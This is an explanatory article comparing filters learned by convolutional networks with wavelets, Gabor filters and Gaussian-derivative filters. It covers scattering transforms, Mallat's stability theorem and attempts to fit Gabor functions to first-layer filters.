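# Features learned by convolutional networks compared with wavelets and other fixed multiscale filters

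## What are convolutional filters, and what are wavelets?

A convolutional network is a kind of neural network, used mostly for images, that processes its input with many small filters. A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of numbers called weights. The computer slides the grid over the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, giving one number per position. A large number means that the patch of image under the grid resembles the grid's pattern. An engineer chooses the number and size of the filters. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on its training images. One network can have more than a hundred million weights, according to *Understanding deep convolutional networks* (Mallat, 2016), a mathematical review.

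Wavelets are filters too, but mathematicians design them without any training data. A wavelet is a wave that dies away quickly and has a mean of zero. Stretched and rotated copies of it separate an image's fine detail from its coarse structure, and features in one direction from those in another. Many trained networks contain filters that look like wavelets, so people say that the network "learns wavelets". That phrase can mean several things, and we need some definitions to tell them apart.

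### Filters, layers and channels

The filter (−1, 0, 1) fits at four positions on a row of six pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, dark on the left and bright on the right. At the first position it covers 0, 0, 0 and gives 0. At the second it covers 0, 0, 1 and gives 1, and at the third it covers 0, 1, 1 and also gives 1. At the fourth it covers 1, 1, 1 and gives 0, because the −1 and the 1 cancel. The output is 0, 1, 1, 0, which is zero on both flat stretches and positive around the edge.

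In strict mathematical usage, convolution reverses the filter before computing the sliding sum. Mallat's formulas follow that convention, while *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) uses the sliding sum from the example without the reversal, as deep-learning texts commonly do. The choice makes no difference for learned filters, since training would produce the mirror image of the same filter.

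A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and these are its channels. A layer of the network takes in some number of channels and puts out another number. Each output channel, or unit, has its own filter for every input channel. The layer adds the filtered results together and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In Mallat's notation, lightly simplified,

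$$x_j(u,k') = \rho\Big(\sum_k \big(x_{j-1}(\cdot,k) \star w_{j,k'}(\cdot,k)\big)(u)\Big),$$

where $u$ is a position, $j$ numbers the layer, $k$ runs over input channels, $k'$ picks the output channel and the star stands for convolution. The function $\rho$ is usually the rectifier, which replaces negative values by zero. Without it a stack of layers would collapse into one big convolution.

The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the original image that affects its output value. With filters three pixels wide, it is three pixels across in the first layer and five in the second. Most networks also downsample, keeping only every second value in each direction. After the first downsampling, neighbouring values lie two pixels apart in the image. If the network downsamples after each layer, the receptive field grows from 3 to 7 to 15 pixels across instead of from 3 to 5 to 7. In Mallat's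 account, the width at layer $j$ grows in proportion to $2^j$. A filter deep in the network is still a tiny grid applied to the previous layer's output, but it can respond to something that fills half the picture.

A standard layer combines neighbouring positions and channels in a single step. With $C$ input channels, $C$ output channels and $k \times k$ filters, it needs $k^2C^2$ weights. *MobileNets* (2017), a design for phones, splits the layer into two steps. The "depthwise" step applies one spatial filter to each channel separately, which takes $k^2C$ weights. The "pointwise" or 1×1 step then mixes the channels at each position, which takes $C^2$ weights. This depthwise-separable layer therefore needs $k^2C + C^2$ weights in total.

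ConvNeXt, a modern depthwise-separable architecture, uses 7×7 filters and has 96 channels in its first stage. By these formulas, a standard layer of that size would need 451,584 weights and the split version 13,920, of which only 4,704 are spatial. At the 768 channels of ConvNeXt's last stage, the spatial share falls to 6%. It is even lower in the real network, because each block has two channel-mixing steps and uses more channels between them. The split therefore gives researchers one clean spatial filter per channel to look at, but most of the weights are in the channel-mixing steps.

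### Why a wavelet must have zero mean

Adding 0.2 to each weight of the earlier filter (−1, 0, 1) gives (−0.8, 0.2, 1.2). On the same row of pixels, the output becomes 0, 1.2, 1.4, 0.6. The last value comes from a stretch with no edge. Because the weights now sum to 0.6, the filter returns 0.6 times the brightness of any flat patch. A flat patch of brightness 2 would give 1.2, the same as the edge gives at the second position, so an output of 1.2 could come from either.

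A wavelet excludes this by definition. Mallat requires a wavelet $\psi$ to be smooth, decay fast and satisfy $\int \psi(u)\,du = 0$. The last condition can be understood through spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. Fine stripes have a high frequency, broad ones a low frequency, and a flat patch has frequency zero. A blurring filter is low-pass, meaning it passes low frequencies. A wavelet is band-pass, meaning it responds to a range of frequencies around some value above zero, and its zero mean guarantees that it does not respond at zero. In a wavelet transform, a separate low-pass filter captures the average brightness, and the wavelets capture only the changes. If the wavelets' weights did not sum to zero, the average brightness would also affect the output of every band.

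A trained filter does not have to sum to zero. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, treat the base level of a learned filter as inessential because, they say, the constant added at each unit (its bias) can compensate for it. That seems too strong, since the compensation is exact only where the local brightness does not vary. In the example, the extra 0.2 adds 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the four outputs, and no single constant can cancel all four. Their eight filters, which represent the typical spatial filters of a trained ConvNeXt, do all sum to zero, but the extraction procedure set their sums to zero, so this cannot count as something the network learned.

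### The standard shapes

The fixed filters in these comparisons all start from the Gaussian, a round blob whose width $\sigma$ sets its scale:

$$g(x,y;\sigma) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

It integrates to one, so it blurs, and it is no wavelet. Its derivatives are another matter. The first derivative in the horizontal direction, $g_x = -(x/\sigma^2)\,g$, has a positive lobe beside a negative one and responds to vertical edges. The sum of the two second derivatives, the Laplacian

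$$\nabla^2 g = \frac{x^2+y^2-2\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}\, g,$$

has a centre of one sign and a surrounding ring of the other, and responds to spots. All of these derivatives have zero mean. Scale-space theory, a branch of computer vision, derives the Gaussian and its derivatives from axioms about how a vision system should behave when the image shifts or changes size, and "scale-space filter" is the common name for the family. On a pixel grid Lindeberg and colleagues build the derivatives by blurring and then applying a small difference filter such as (−½, 0, ½), which is the filter of the worked example at half strength.

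A difference of Gaussians, $g(x,y;\sigma_1) - g(x,y;\sigma_2)$ with $\sigma_1 < \sigma_2$, subtracts a wide blob from a narrow one. The result has a bright centre, a dark surround and an integral of zero. It resembles an upside-down Laplacian of a Gaussian because Gaussian blurring obeys the diffusion equation, in which the change per unit of variance equals half the Laplacian. If the two variances differ by a small amount $\Delta s$, subtracting the wider Gaussian from the narrower one therefore gives about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta s\,\nabla^2 g$.

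Gabor filters have more stripes. A Gabor filter is a sinusoid under a Gaussian envelope, and *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) writes it as

$$G(x,y) = A\, e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta) - \phi\Big),$$

with wavelength $\lambda$, orientation $\theta$ and phase $\phi$. At phase 0 there is a bright stripe in the middle with dark ones beside it, and at phase $\pi/2$ a bright stripe next to a dark one, much like a Gaussian derivative. The shape has a history in neuroscience: in the 1980s Marcelja and Daugman showed that it describes the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex remarkably well, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts.

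A Gabor filter at phase 0 does not quite have zero mean. Its total is $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$ times that of its envelope, which for a width of 2.201 and a wavelength of 5.66, values from the Gabor study just named, comes to about 5%. The Morlet wavelet removes the remainder. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, define it as

$$\psi(u) = C_1\big(e^{iu\cdot\xi} - C_2\big)\, e^{-|u|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

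where $\xi$ is the frequency of the wave and $C_2$ takes whatever value makes the integral vanish. For their own settings, $\sigma = 0.85$ and $|\xi| = 3\pi/4$, that is about 0.13, which is no small correction. The filter is complex-valued: its real part is the symmetric stripe pattern and its imaginary part the antisymmetric one. Seen in spatial frequency, as *Unsupervised Searches for Cosmological Parity Violation* (2024) describes it, the Morlet wavelet is a Gaussian window around a nonzero frequency, less a second Gaussian at frequency zero.

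### From one wavelet to a filter bank

One Morlet wavelet responds to one scale and one direction. To cover the others, stretch it by powers of two and turn it through a set of angles. In the notation of *Wavelet Scattering Networks for Identifying Radio Galaxy Morphologies* (2024),

$$\psi_{j,l}(x) = 2^{-2j}\,\psi\big(2^{-j} r_l^{-1} x\big),$$

where $r_l$ is a rotation and $2^j$ the stretch. Each copy occupies a blob in the plane of spatial frequencies. Rotation moves the blob around a ring, and doubling the width of the filter moves it to a ring of half the radius. A Gaussian low-pass filter fills the hole in the middle. With four scales and four angles, as in one of Mallat's illustrations, the bank has sixteen wavelets and one low-pass filter. If the blobs leave no gaps in the plane, the image can be recovered from the outputs.

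Daubechies wavelets are used for compact decompositions that can be inverted exactly. They are orthogonal, meaning that the pointwise products of any two different wavelets sum to zero. One level of the transform filters an image's rows and then its columns, producing four images at half the width and height: a coarse copy, the horizontal edges, the vertical edges and the diagonal detail. The Morlet bank is redundant and distinguishes directions more finely.

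A cascade of small filters, with downsampling in between, produces the whole bank of wavelets, including the large ones. Each wavelet at scale $2^j$ comes from applying a small filter to the blurred image from the previous scale. Mallat describes this cascade as central to deep network architectures. In the comparison with learned filters, scale can therefore come from both the width of a filter's pattern and the depth of its layer.

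### What "the network learns wavelets" can mean

The narrowest reading is that each individual filter has the shape of a wavelet. The test is to fit one of the formulas above to the learned weights and measure the error.

A looser claim is that the filters span the same space as a set of wavelets, meaning that weighted sums of either set can produce the other. For example, the derivative in any direction $\varphi$ is $\cos\varphi\,\partial_x + \sin\varphi\,\partial_y$, so a horizontal and a vertical derivative span all the oblique ones. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) prove in *The Power of Linear Combinations* that networks can form such sums, because a standard spatial convolution followed directly by a 1×1 convolution is equivalent to a single convolution whose filters are weighted sums of the original ones.

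But we can infer little about a filter's shape from knowing that it lies in the span of a given set. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026), every filter is by construction a weighted sum of a Gaussian and its derivatives, yet the trained filters vary far more than those components do, and some do not even have zero mean. A claim about span can also be trivial, because any nine linearly independent 3×3 filters span all 3×3 filters, even if the nine are random. In a depthwise-separable network, each spatial filter also works on a different channel, so the next step never adds the outputs of two filters applied to the same input. Lindeberg and colleagues accept this and limit their own argument about span to the population of filters.

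A further claim is that the filters form an organised bank, with regular steps in scale and orientation and no gaps. Filters can have the right shapes without forming such a bank. Six of the eight ConvNeXt filters resemble first derivatives of a Gaussian, but all six point horizontally or vertically, at roughly two scales. The set has no counterpart of the mixed second derivative, which is needed to build second derivatives in oblique directions.

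The strongest claim is that the whole network computes what a wavelet network computes. One such wavelet network is the scattering transform, a cascade of fixed wavelets in which each filtering is followed by an absolute value. This claim depends on the channel weights as much as on the spatial filters, so a network can take all its spatial filters from a wavelet bank and still compute something different. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a model whose spatial filters all come from a wavelet bank by design. Each of its eleven layers applies the same nine fixed filters, Morlet wavelets at eight orientations and one low-pass filter, which turn the three colour channels of the input into 27. The model learns only the 1×1 weights that mix the channels. Mallat argues that a good classifier has to depart from standard wavelets and adapt its filters to keep images of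 different classes separate.

Much of the evidence in this field comes from replacing learned filters with fixed ones and measuring the effect on accuracy. Lindeberg and colleagues did this with ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a small version of the architecture, on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. They swapped every spatial filter for the nearest of eight idealised scale-space filters, rescaled and with a constant added to all its weights. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 65.7%. When they instead trained a network with the eight filters frozen from the start, it reached 82.5%. The second result shows that a network can classify images about as accurately with such filters, but the 17-point loss in the first is hard to reconcile with the learned filters being nearly identical to them. Even that swap favoured the idealised shapes, because it allowed an added constant, the same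 alteration that spoiled the edge filter above.

A learned filter that can be replaced by a wavelet was not necessarily a wavelet itself. Gavrikov and Keuper froze the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, architectures with a 1×1 step after the spatial one, such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2, lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Architectures without that step lost at least 16. Random filters could replace the learned ones wherever the channel weights could recombine them, but that does not mean the learned filters were random. An auditor who wants to know what a particular trained network relies on needs to know what its filters were.

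## How does a network built from fixed wavelets work, and what does it guarantee?

A scattering network passes an image through a cascade of fixed wavelets and absolute values, and only the classifier at the end learns from data. Mallat (2011) worked out the mathematics in *Group Invariant Scattering*, and Bruna and Mallat used the network to classify handwritten digits and textures. Because the filters are so regular, one can prove a limit on how much the output changes when the image shifts or bends.

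Two images of the same handwritten digit rarely line up. One digit may sit three pixels further left or lean a little more, which can make the images very different pixel by pixel. Useful features should therefore ignore small shifts, but they shouldn't ignore every distortion because, as Bruna and Mallat point out, a 1 can be deformed into a 7. They require only that a small distortion cause a small change in the features.

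### From one filter to a cascade

Sliding the edge filter (−1, 0, 1) along a row of stripes, 0, 0, 1, 1, repeating, gives 1, 1, −1, −1, repeating. If the stripes shift by a pixel, so does the output. Averaging the output along the row removes this dependence on position, but the average is zero, as it is for any repeating pattern, because the filter's weights sum to zero. No further linear step that treats all positions alike can change that. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 1 at every position, so the average is 1 wherever the stripes begin.

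Other nonlinear functions would also give a nonzero average. Bruna and Mallat set three requirements: the function must give the same result whether applied before or after a distortion, preserve the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values), and never increase the distance between two signals. Only the modulus meets all three, up to a constant phase factor. If the real and imaginary parts of a complex Morlet wavelet give outputs $a$ and $b$, the modulus is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which smoothly tracks the strength of an oscillation. With a real wavelet, the absolute value would have a kink wherever the output crosses zero.

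Averaging discards detail, however. Suppose an image contains two sets of vertical stripes, one with 100 cycles across the width and an amplitude of 1, the other with 90 cycles and an amplitude of 0.5, and one wavelet responds equally to both. The modulus of its output rises and falls between 0.25 and 0.75 ten times across the image, because the two frequencies differ by 10. Its average is about 0.53. A single set of stripes with an amplitude of 1.06 would give the same average, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two images. A second wavelet, tuned to about 10 cycles and applied to the modulus, can distinguish them because it responds to this variation in the first image and gives zero for the second. Taking the modulus of that response and averaging it gives another number that changes little when the image shifts slightly.

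The scattering transform repeats this step. A path $p$ lists the wavelets to apply, one after another, and each entry $\lambda$ stands for one scale and one orientation. Starting from the image itself,

$$U[\emptyset]x = x,\qquad U[p+\lambda]x = \big|\,U[p]x \star \psi_\lambda\,\big|,\qquad S_J[p]x = U[p]x \star \phi_{2^J},$$

where $p+\lambda$ is the path $p$ with one more wavelet at its end and $\phi_{2^J}$ is a blurring filter of width proportional to $2^J$. For a path of two wavelets, the output is $\big||x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|\star\phi_{2^J}$. The number of wavelets in a path is its order, and the order-zero output is just the blurred image. Most convolutional networks deliver only their last layer to the classifier, but this one delivers the averages from every layer.

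With six orientations and two scales, there is one blurred image and there are 12 first-order outputs. Of the 144 possible second-order outputs, only the 36 that go from the fine scale to the coarse one matter, which makes 49 outputs in total. The others are negligible because the modulus varies more slowly than the wave it came from, so a second wavelet at the same or a finer scale hardly responds to it. In general, there are $C^m\binom{J}{m}$ useful outputs of order $m$ for $C$ orientations and $J$ scales. Since the outputs are blurred, one value every $2^J$ pixels in each direction is enough. At two scales, 49 numbers describe a block of 16 pixels, so the representation is larger than the image. At seven scales, 799 numbers describe a block of 16,384 pixels. In the two-scale case, Bruna and Mallat leave out the blurred image and reduce the remaining 48 numbers to 24 with a cosine transform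 across scales and angles, because neighbouring outputs are strongly correlated.

They also measured where an image's energy ends up, using Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with each image's mean set to zero:

| Averaging width (pixels) | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.1% | 4.9% | – | – |
| 8 | 76.3% | 21.9% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 32 | 44.6% | 45.3% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
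| 128 | 0% | 73.4% | 22.0% | 3.6% |

Removing more through averaging leaves more for the later layers to recover. Even at the largest width, very little energy remains beyond order three, and Bruna and Mallat stop at order two in their classifiers. Mallat proves that the total energy of all the outputs equals the energy of the image if the wavelets meet a certain condition. The spline wavelets used for the table meet this condition, but the Morlet wavelets that Bruna and Mallat use for classification meet it only approximately and can lose up to a quarter of the energy in a single filtering step.

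### The stability theorem

A Fourier transform offers a much simpler way to ignore shifts. It splits the whole image into pure waves, and shifting the image changes only their phases, not their strengths. Mallat looks for another method because this one handles stretching poorly.

If an image with 100 stripes across it is stretched by 1%, only 99 stripes fit across the same width. The Fourier transform has a separate band for each whole number of cycles, so the energy moves from band 100 to band 99. The two spectra then have no overlap, just as if the images were unrelated. The same stretch would move a pattern of five stripes only to 4.95, so its energy would stay mostly in its original band. The change in the spectrum therefore grows with frequency. Mallat shows that for a localised wave of frequency $\xi$ and a stretch $s$, the change is proportional to $s|\xi|$, which has no upper limit.

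A wavelet's band widens as its frequency rises. With Bruna and Mallat's settings for the Morlet wavelet, the standard deviation of the band is half its central frequency, so a wavelet centred on 100 cycles has a standard deviation of about 50. If the frequency of a stripe pattern drops by 1%, from 100 cycles to 99, this wavelet's response changes by less than 0.1%. For stripes at 150 cycles, on the slope of the band, the same 1% drop changes the response by 3%. At four times these frequencies, a 1% drop is four times as large, but the band is also four times as wide, so the percentage changes in response stay the same.

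The theorem turns this into a bound for the whole cascade. Let $\tau(u)$ be the displacement of the image at position $u$, so that the distorted image is $L_\tau x(u) = x(u-\tau(u))$. For paths of fewer than $m$ wavelets, Mallat proves that

$$\|S_J(L_\tau x) - S_J x\| \;\le\; C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty + \|\nabla\tau\|_\infty \max\!\Big(\log\frac{\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty}{\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty},\,1\Big) + \|H\tau\|_\infty\right).$$

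Here $\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest displacement, $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest local stretch, $\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the displacements of two points, and $\|H\tau\|_\infty$ is the size of the second derivatives, which is small when the stretch varies gently. The first term accounts for shifts and shrinks as the averaging window widens. The other two account for distortion and are zero when every point moves by the same displacement.

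Stretching a row of 256 pixels by 1% about its centre moves the end pixels by 1.28 pixels. With an averaging width of 8, which suits handwritten digits, the first term is 0.16 and the second is 0.01 times the logarithm of 256, or about 0.055. Most of the bound therefore comes from the movement of the pixels rather than from the distortion itself. At a width of 128, the first term falls to 0.01. The theorem gives no value for $C$, so these figures show the relative size of the terms but don't predict how much the output changes.

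The wavelets must satisfy the energy condition, and the displacement must be twice differentiable with a local stretch of at most ½. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, point out that a step of the proof needs a limit of $1/(2d)$ in $d$ dimensions, which is ¼ for images. They add that, for networks of unlimited depth, the theorem holds only for images on which a certain infinite sum is finite, and that it seems difficult to establish which images those are. This criticism is fair, but it does not affect a network with two or three layers. They also object that the bound grows without limit as the averaging window widens, quoting it in a form where the stretch term is multiplied by $J$. The logarithm in Mallat's own form prevents this growth on an image of finite size.

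For a plain stretch, the bound is also about as tight as it can be. Stretching a signal changes its energy, so the output of a transform that preserves energy must change too. In one dimension, Mallat finds that the output must move by at least half the stretch times $\|x\|$. *Group Invariant Scattering* measures all these distances by squared differences. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) extends the stability result to operators that average over the whole plane and use other powers $q$, with $1 < q \le 2$. It leaves open whether the result holds for $q=1$, with the comment that the answer is most likely no.

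### Textures, and what an average can estimate

A photograph of gravel looks much the same wherever it is cropped, so statisticians can model the texture as one random draw from a stationary process, a source of random images whose statistics are the same at every position. Expected values of this process help classify the texture, but estimating them normally means averaging over many draws. A single large image can serve instead, because distant patches of it behave much like separate draws.

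The scattering transform averages over a window of positions, so each output estimates one expected value, $E(U[p]X)$, from one image. The estimate has no systematic error, and its random error shrinks as the window widens. On the Brodatz album of textures, Bruna and Mallat found that the total variance fell from 85% of the signal's energy at a window width of 2 pixels to 2.5% at 128 pixels. Numerical experiments show this decay for most image textures, but it has not been proved for all of them.

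The order of the outputs determines which statistics they capture. First-order outputs depend mostly on the power spectrum, the energy at each frequency. Outputs of order $m$ depend on products of up to $2^m$ pixel values, so second-order outputs depend on products of up to four. Bruna and Mallat show the difference with two textures that have the same power spectrum but look nothing alike. They measured the squared distance from one texture's outputs to the other's expected outputs, divided by the other's random variation. This ratio was 1 at first order, where the textures were indistinguishable, and 5 at second order.

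They then tested classification on CUReT, a set of photographs of 61 materials under varying light and viewpoint. With 46 training images per material, the power spectrum gave an error of 1%, first-order scattering 0.5% and second-order scattering 0.2%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, second-order scattering had an error of 0.43% with 60,000 training images, against 0.53% for a convolutional network of the time with learned filters. With 300 training images, the error was 4.7% for scattering and 7.2% for the learned network. The fixed filters helped most when data were scarce, which makes sense for a task where shifts and bends account for most of the variation within a class.

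The small-data result came from a simple classifier that fits a flat, low-dimensional space to the scattering outputs for each digit, then assigns a new image to the digit whose space is nearest to the image's outputs. This works because, by the stability theorem, small distortions move the outputs along nearly straight directions, which a flat space can contain.

Mallat's 2016 review shows what the outputs retain by reconstructing images from them. Starting from random noise, a computer adjusts an image until its first- and second-order outputs match those of a target. With eight orientations and a window as wide as the image, an image $N$ pixels wide has roughly $(8\log_2 N)^2/2$ outputs, or about 2,000 for a 256 × 256 image (65,536 pixels). The reconstructed textures reproduced the originals' geometry more faithfully than Gaussian noise with the same power spectrum. An image with very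 sparse wavelet outputs (nearly all zero) was recovered almost perfectly except for its position, but the reconstruction of a motorcycle photograph lost patterns that most classification tasks would need.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem limits how far apart two outputs can be, so a network that returned zero for every image would satisfy it. Energy conservation rules out that extreme case, but it does not guarantee that images of cats and dogs get different outputs. Widening the averaging window can even make classification harder, because Mallat proves that it never increases the distance between the outputs of two images, whether they are versions of the same image or belong to different classes. Bruna and Mallat therefore chose the window by testing on labelled images, which gave 8 pixels for digits and the full width of 200 pixels for the CUReT textures. The theory describes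 how each window size affects the response to shifts and distortions, but labelled data are needed to determine how much of each to ignore.

Object photographs are harder to classify because objects of the same kind can differ by more than a small distortion. A chair, for example, can have four legs or a single pedestal. Bruna and Mallat accept that for collections such as Caltech-101 the features have to adapt to training data. They suggest keeping the scattering transform for the first two layers and learning the filters in the layers above.

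The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network is stable, because its proof relies on the shapes of the wavelets and on every step preserving or shrinking distances, and training enforces neither condition. Mallat notes in the 2016 review that some trained networks react strongly to tiny changes in the image, which happens when the weights of successive layers amplify differences. The stability of trained networks in practice therefore has to be measured.

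### Do the filters have to be wavelets?

Wiatowski and Bölcskei set out to prove similar guarantees for almost any filters, including random and learned ones. Their nonlinearity can be a rectifier, a sigmoid or any other function that limits how much it amplifies differences, and each layer may end with pooling, which means averaging or downsampling. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, is not covered. The central condition is that no layer increases distances. If $\hat g_\lambda(\omega)$ is the response of filter $\lambda$ at frequency $\omega$, then with a rectifier and plain downsampling it is enough that

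$$\sum_\lambda |\hat g_\lambda(\omega)|^2 \le 1$$

at every frequency. One can always achieve this by scaling down the weights.

Their first result is that if layer $n$ downsamples by a factor $S_n$, shifting the image by $t$ changes the features of that layer by at most $2\pi K|t|\,\|x\|/(S_1\cdots S_n)$, where the constant $K$ depends on the output filters. Five layers that each halve the resolution reduce the bound by a factor of 32. Without pooling, the features move along with the image, however deep the network is. With pooling, invariance grows with depth, as practitioners had reported for trained networks, whereas in Mallat's transform it comes from the width of the averaging window and is the same in every layer. Early layers are better for tasks such as locating the corners of the eyes in a face, where the features should move with the image. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski,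 Tschannen and colleagues, 2016) later extended the theory to sampled signals and tested it on digits and facial landmarks.

The second result limits how much distortion can change the features. For an image with no frequencies above $R$, they change by at most $C\,R\,\|\tau\|_\infty\|x\|$. Wiatowski and Bölcskei conclude that the network's structure limits this sensitivity, whatever the filters. This is true of their bound, but the bound is much weaker than Mallat's. Their proof shows that a slightly distorted smooth image is close to the original, then uses the fact that the network does not increase distances. Any map that does not increase distances satisfies the same bound, as they note. One such map returns the image unchanged. Another is the list of Fourier strengths, which Mallat uses as an example of instability. It satisfies the bound because the permitted change grows with frequency,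 just as the Fourier error does. Photographs have sharp edges and therefore high frequencies, and Wiatowski and Bölcskei acknowledge that a large $R$ makes the bound uninformative. They refer to separate bounds for images made of smooth regions with sharp boundaries, which also depend on the images rather than the filters.

Pooling can therefore provide shift invariance without wavelets. Wavelets do matter for distortion at high frequencies, where Mallat's bound has no factor $R$. Other filters might also avoid this factor, but this does not follow from the general theorem.

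The general result is also hard to apply to a trained network, because scaling down the weights to satisfy its condition shrinks the differences between classes. If each of ten rectifier layers can amplify a difference threefold, dividing every layer's weights by three makes the theorem apply, but the resulting bound for the original network is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times weaker. The network in the theorem is also a tree, like the scattering transform. Each filter takes one channel from the previous layer and no step adds channels together, whereas ordinary convolutional networks add them in every layer.

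### Letting the channels combine

Mallat's 2016 review proposes a role for those sums. The first layer of a scattering transform with eight orientations has eight channels per scale, spaced 22.5° apart. Turning the image by 22.5° moves the response in the third orientation channel to the fourth and rotates its position in the image. Orientation thus behaves like an extra coordinate, so a network can slide a filter across neighbouring orientations as it does across positions, then take the modulus and average over all orientations. The result doesn't change when the image rotates, but it still distinguishes a corner, where two orientations meet, from a single edge. A tree of separate channels cannot do this because it never combines responses from different orientations.

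Mallat generalises the idea to any transformation that leaves the class of an image unchanged. Each layer turns one of these transformations into a movement along its channels, and the next layer filters and averages along that movement. Early layers might handle rotation, scale or coloured light, and deep ones changes as complicated as the difference between two styles of chair. He proves that if each layer keeps the previous layer's transformations and adds a new set, then every layer is a generalised convolution over channels as well as positions, with weights that repeat along the channels as ordinary filters repeat across the image.

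So much averaging could merge images that belong to different classes. Mallat proposes that the network avoids this because its channels form separate groups, which he calls fibres, and it averages only within a fibre. Two similar images on opposite sides of a class boundary can then activate different fibres and stay separate. Which images need separating depends on the task, so he prefers adapted filters to standard wavelets.

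The network does not store these groups. Training adjusts only the weights, so Mallat calls the groups "mathematical ghosts behind filters". He calls the proposal only a framework, does not analyse how training would find such weights, and says that general deep networks need not follow the layer-by-layer structure beyond ordinary shifts. If a layer does handle rotation this way, the weights connecting the third orientation to the fourth should resemble those connecting the fourth to the fifth, after adjusting for the rotation. The review does not check this in the channel weights of any trained network.

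## What do the filters in the first layer look like, and why?

The first layer of a convolutional network is the easiest to inspect because its weights multiply pixel values. Each filter has one grid of weights each for red, green and blue, and together these make a small colour picture of the pattern the filter responds to. In deeper layers, the weights multiply the outputs of earlier filters, so a picture of them is much harder to interpret.

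The usual example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012, reprinted 2017). Its first layer has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels, which hold about 35,000 of the network's 60 million weights. *GaborNet* (2019) reproduces them as pictures. Many show stripes at various angles that fade towards the border, like a Gabor filter, and others are soft blobs of colour.

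The striped filters look nearly grey because they apply much the same pattern to red, green and blue, so they respond to brightness. A colour blob might instead have positive weights for red and negative weights for green, which cancel on a grey patch but give a large output on a red one. Its weights within each colour all have the same sign, so it blurs the image and does not pick out edges. A wavelet bank designed for grey images has no equivalent filter.

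### Where the stripes disappear

ResNet, a later family of networks, uses 7×7 filters in its first layer, and the stripes are still visible. VGG16 uses 3×3 filters, which have room for a bright stripe between two dark ones but not for a pattern that fades out. Three such layers in a row cover 7×7 pixels, but the rectifiers between them prevent them from being combined into a single 7×7 filter to look at.

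ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate 4×4 patches and applies each first-layer filter once per patch. An edge that crosses the border between two patches is split between two outputs, and the filters are too small to hold a pattern that fades gradually toward its edges. The 7×7 spatial filters that Lindeberg and colleagues modelled come after this layer, so their resemblance to Gaussian derivatives applies to patterns in its outputs rather than in the pixels.

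The training images matter as well, and training on photographs does not guarantee Gabor filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) finds colour patches instead of oriented stripes in first-layer filters trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Its score for Gabor-likeness is the peak of a filter's frequency spectrum divided by the mean, which is high when one frequency dominates. Filters averaged 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 with random starting weights, with standard deviations of about 0.5 in both cases.

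### Fitting a Gabor function

To measure the resemblance, one first averages the three colour grids into one and then looks for the Gabor function closest to it. The Gabor formula given earlier has five adjustable numbers: amplitude, width, wavelength, orientation and phase. The fit adds two for the position of the centre and one for the aspect ratio $\gamma$, which changes the envelope to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

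where $x'$ and $y'$ are distances from the centre across and along the stripes. The aspect ratio is 1 for a round envelope and smaller for one stretched along the stripes.

The starting guess for the fit comes from the filter's spectrum. If the spectrum peaks at two cycles across an 11-pixel grid, the wavelength is about 5.5 pixels. An optimiser then adjusts all eight parameters of the Gabor function to minimise the sum of squared differences between the function and the filter's weights. Dividing the remaining sum by the sum of the squared weights gives the share that the Gabor function fails to explain. If the correlation between filter and fit is 0.9, that share is 19%.

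A Gabor function has eight adjustable parameters, far fewer than the 121 weights of an 11×11 filter. A 3×3 filter has only nine weights, so a Gabor function can approximate almost any pattern on it, including noise.

In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) fitted a Gabor function with a round envelope to every filter of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. In AlexNet's first layer, the median root-mean-square error was below 0.04, and 95% of the errors were below 0.15. They conclude that the fits are good, noting for comparison that adding about 6% noise to an ideal Gabor filter produced an error of 0.04.

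These errors are hard to interpret because they depend on the size of the weights, and Hadji and Wildes report no rescaling of the filters. If a filter's weights are all around 0.02 in size, an all-zero "fit" has an error of only about 0.02. The first layer had the largest errors in all three networks, even though its stripes are the easiest to see. Hadji and Wildes take this as a sign that oriented structure becomes stronger with depth, but smaller weights or smaller grids in the later layers could produce the same trend.

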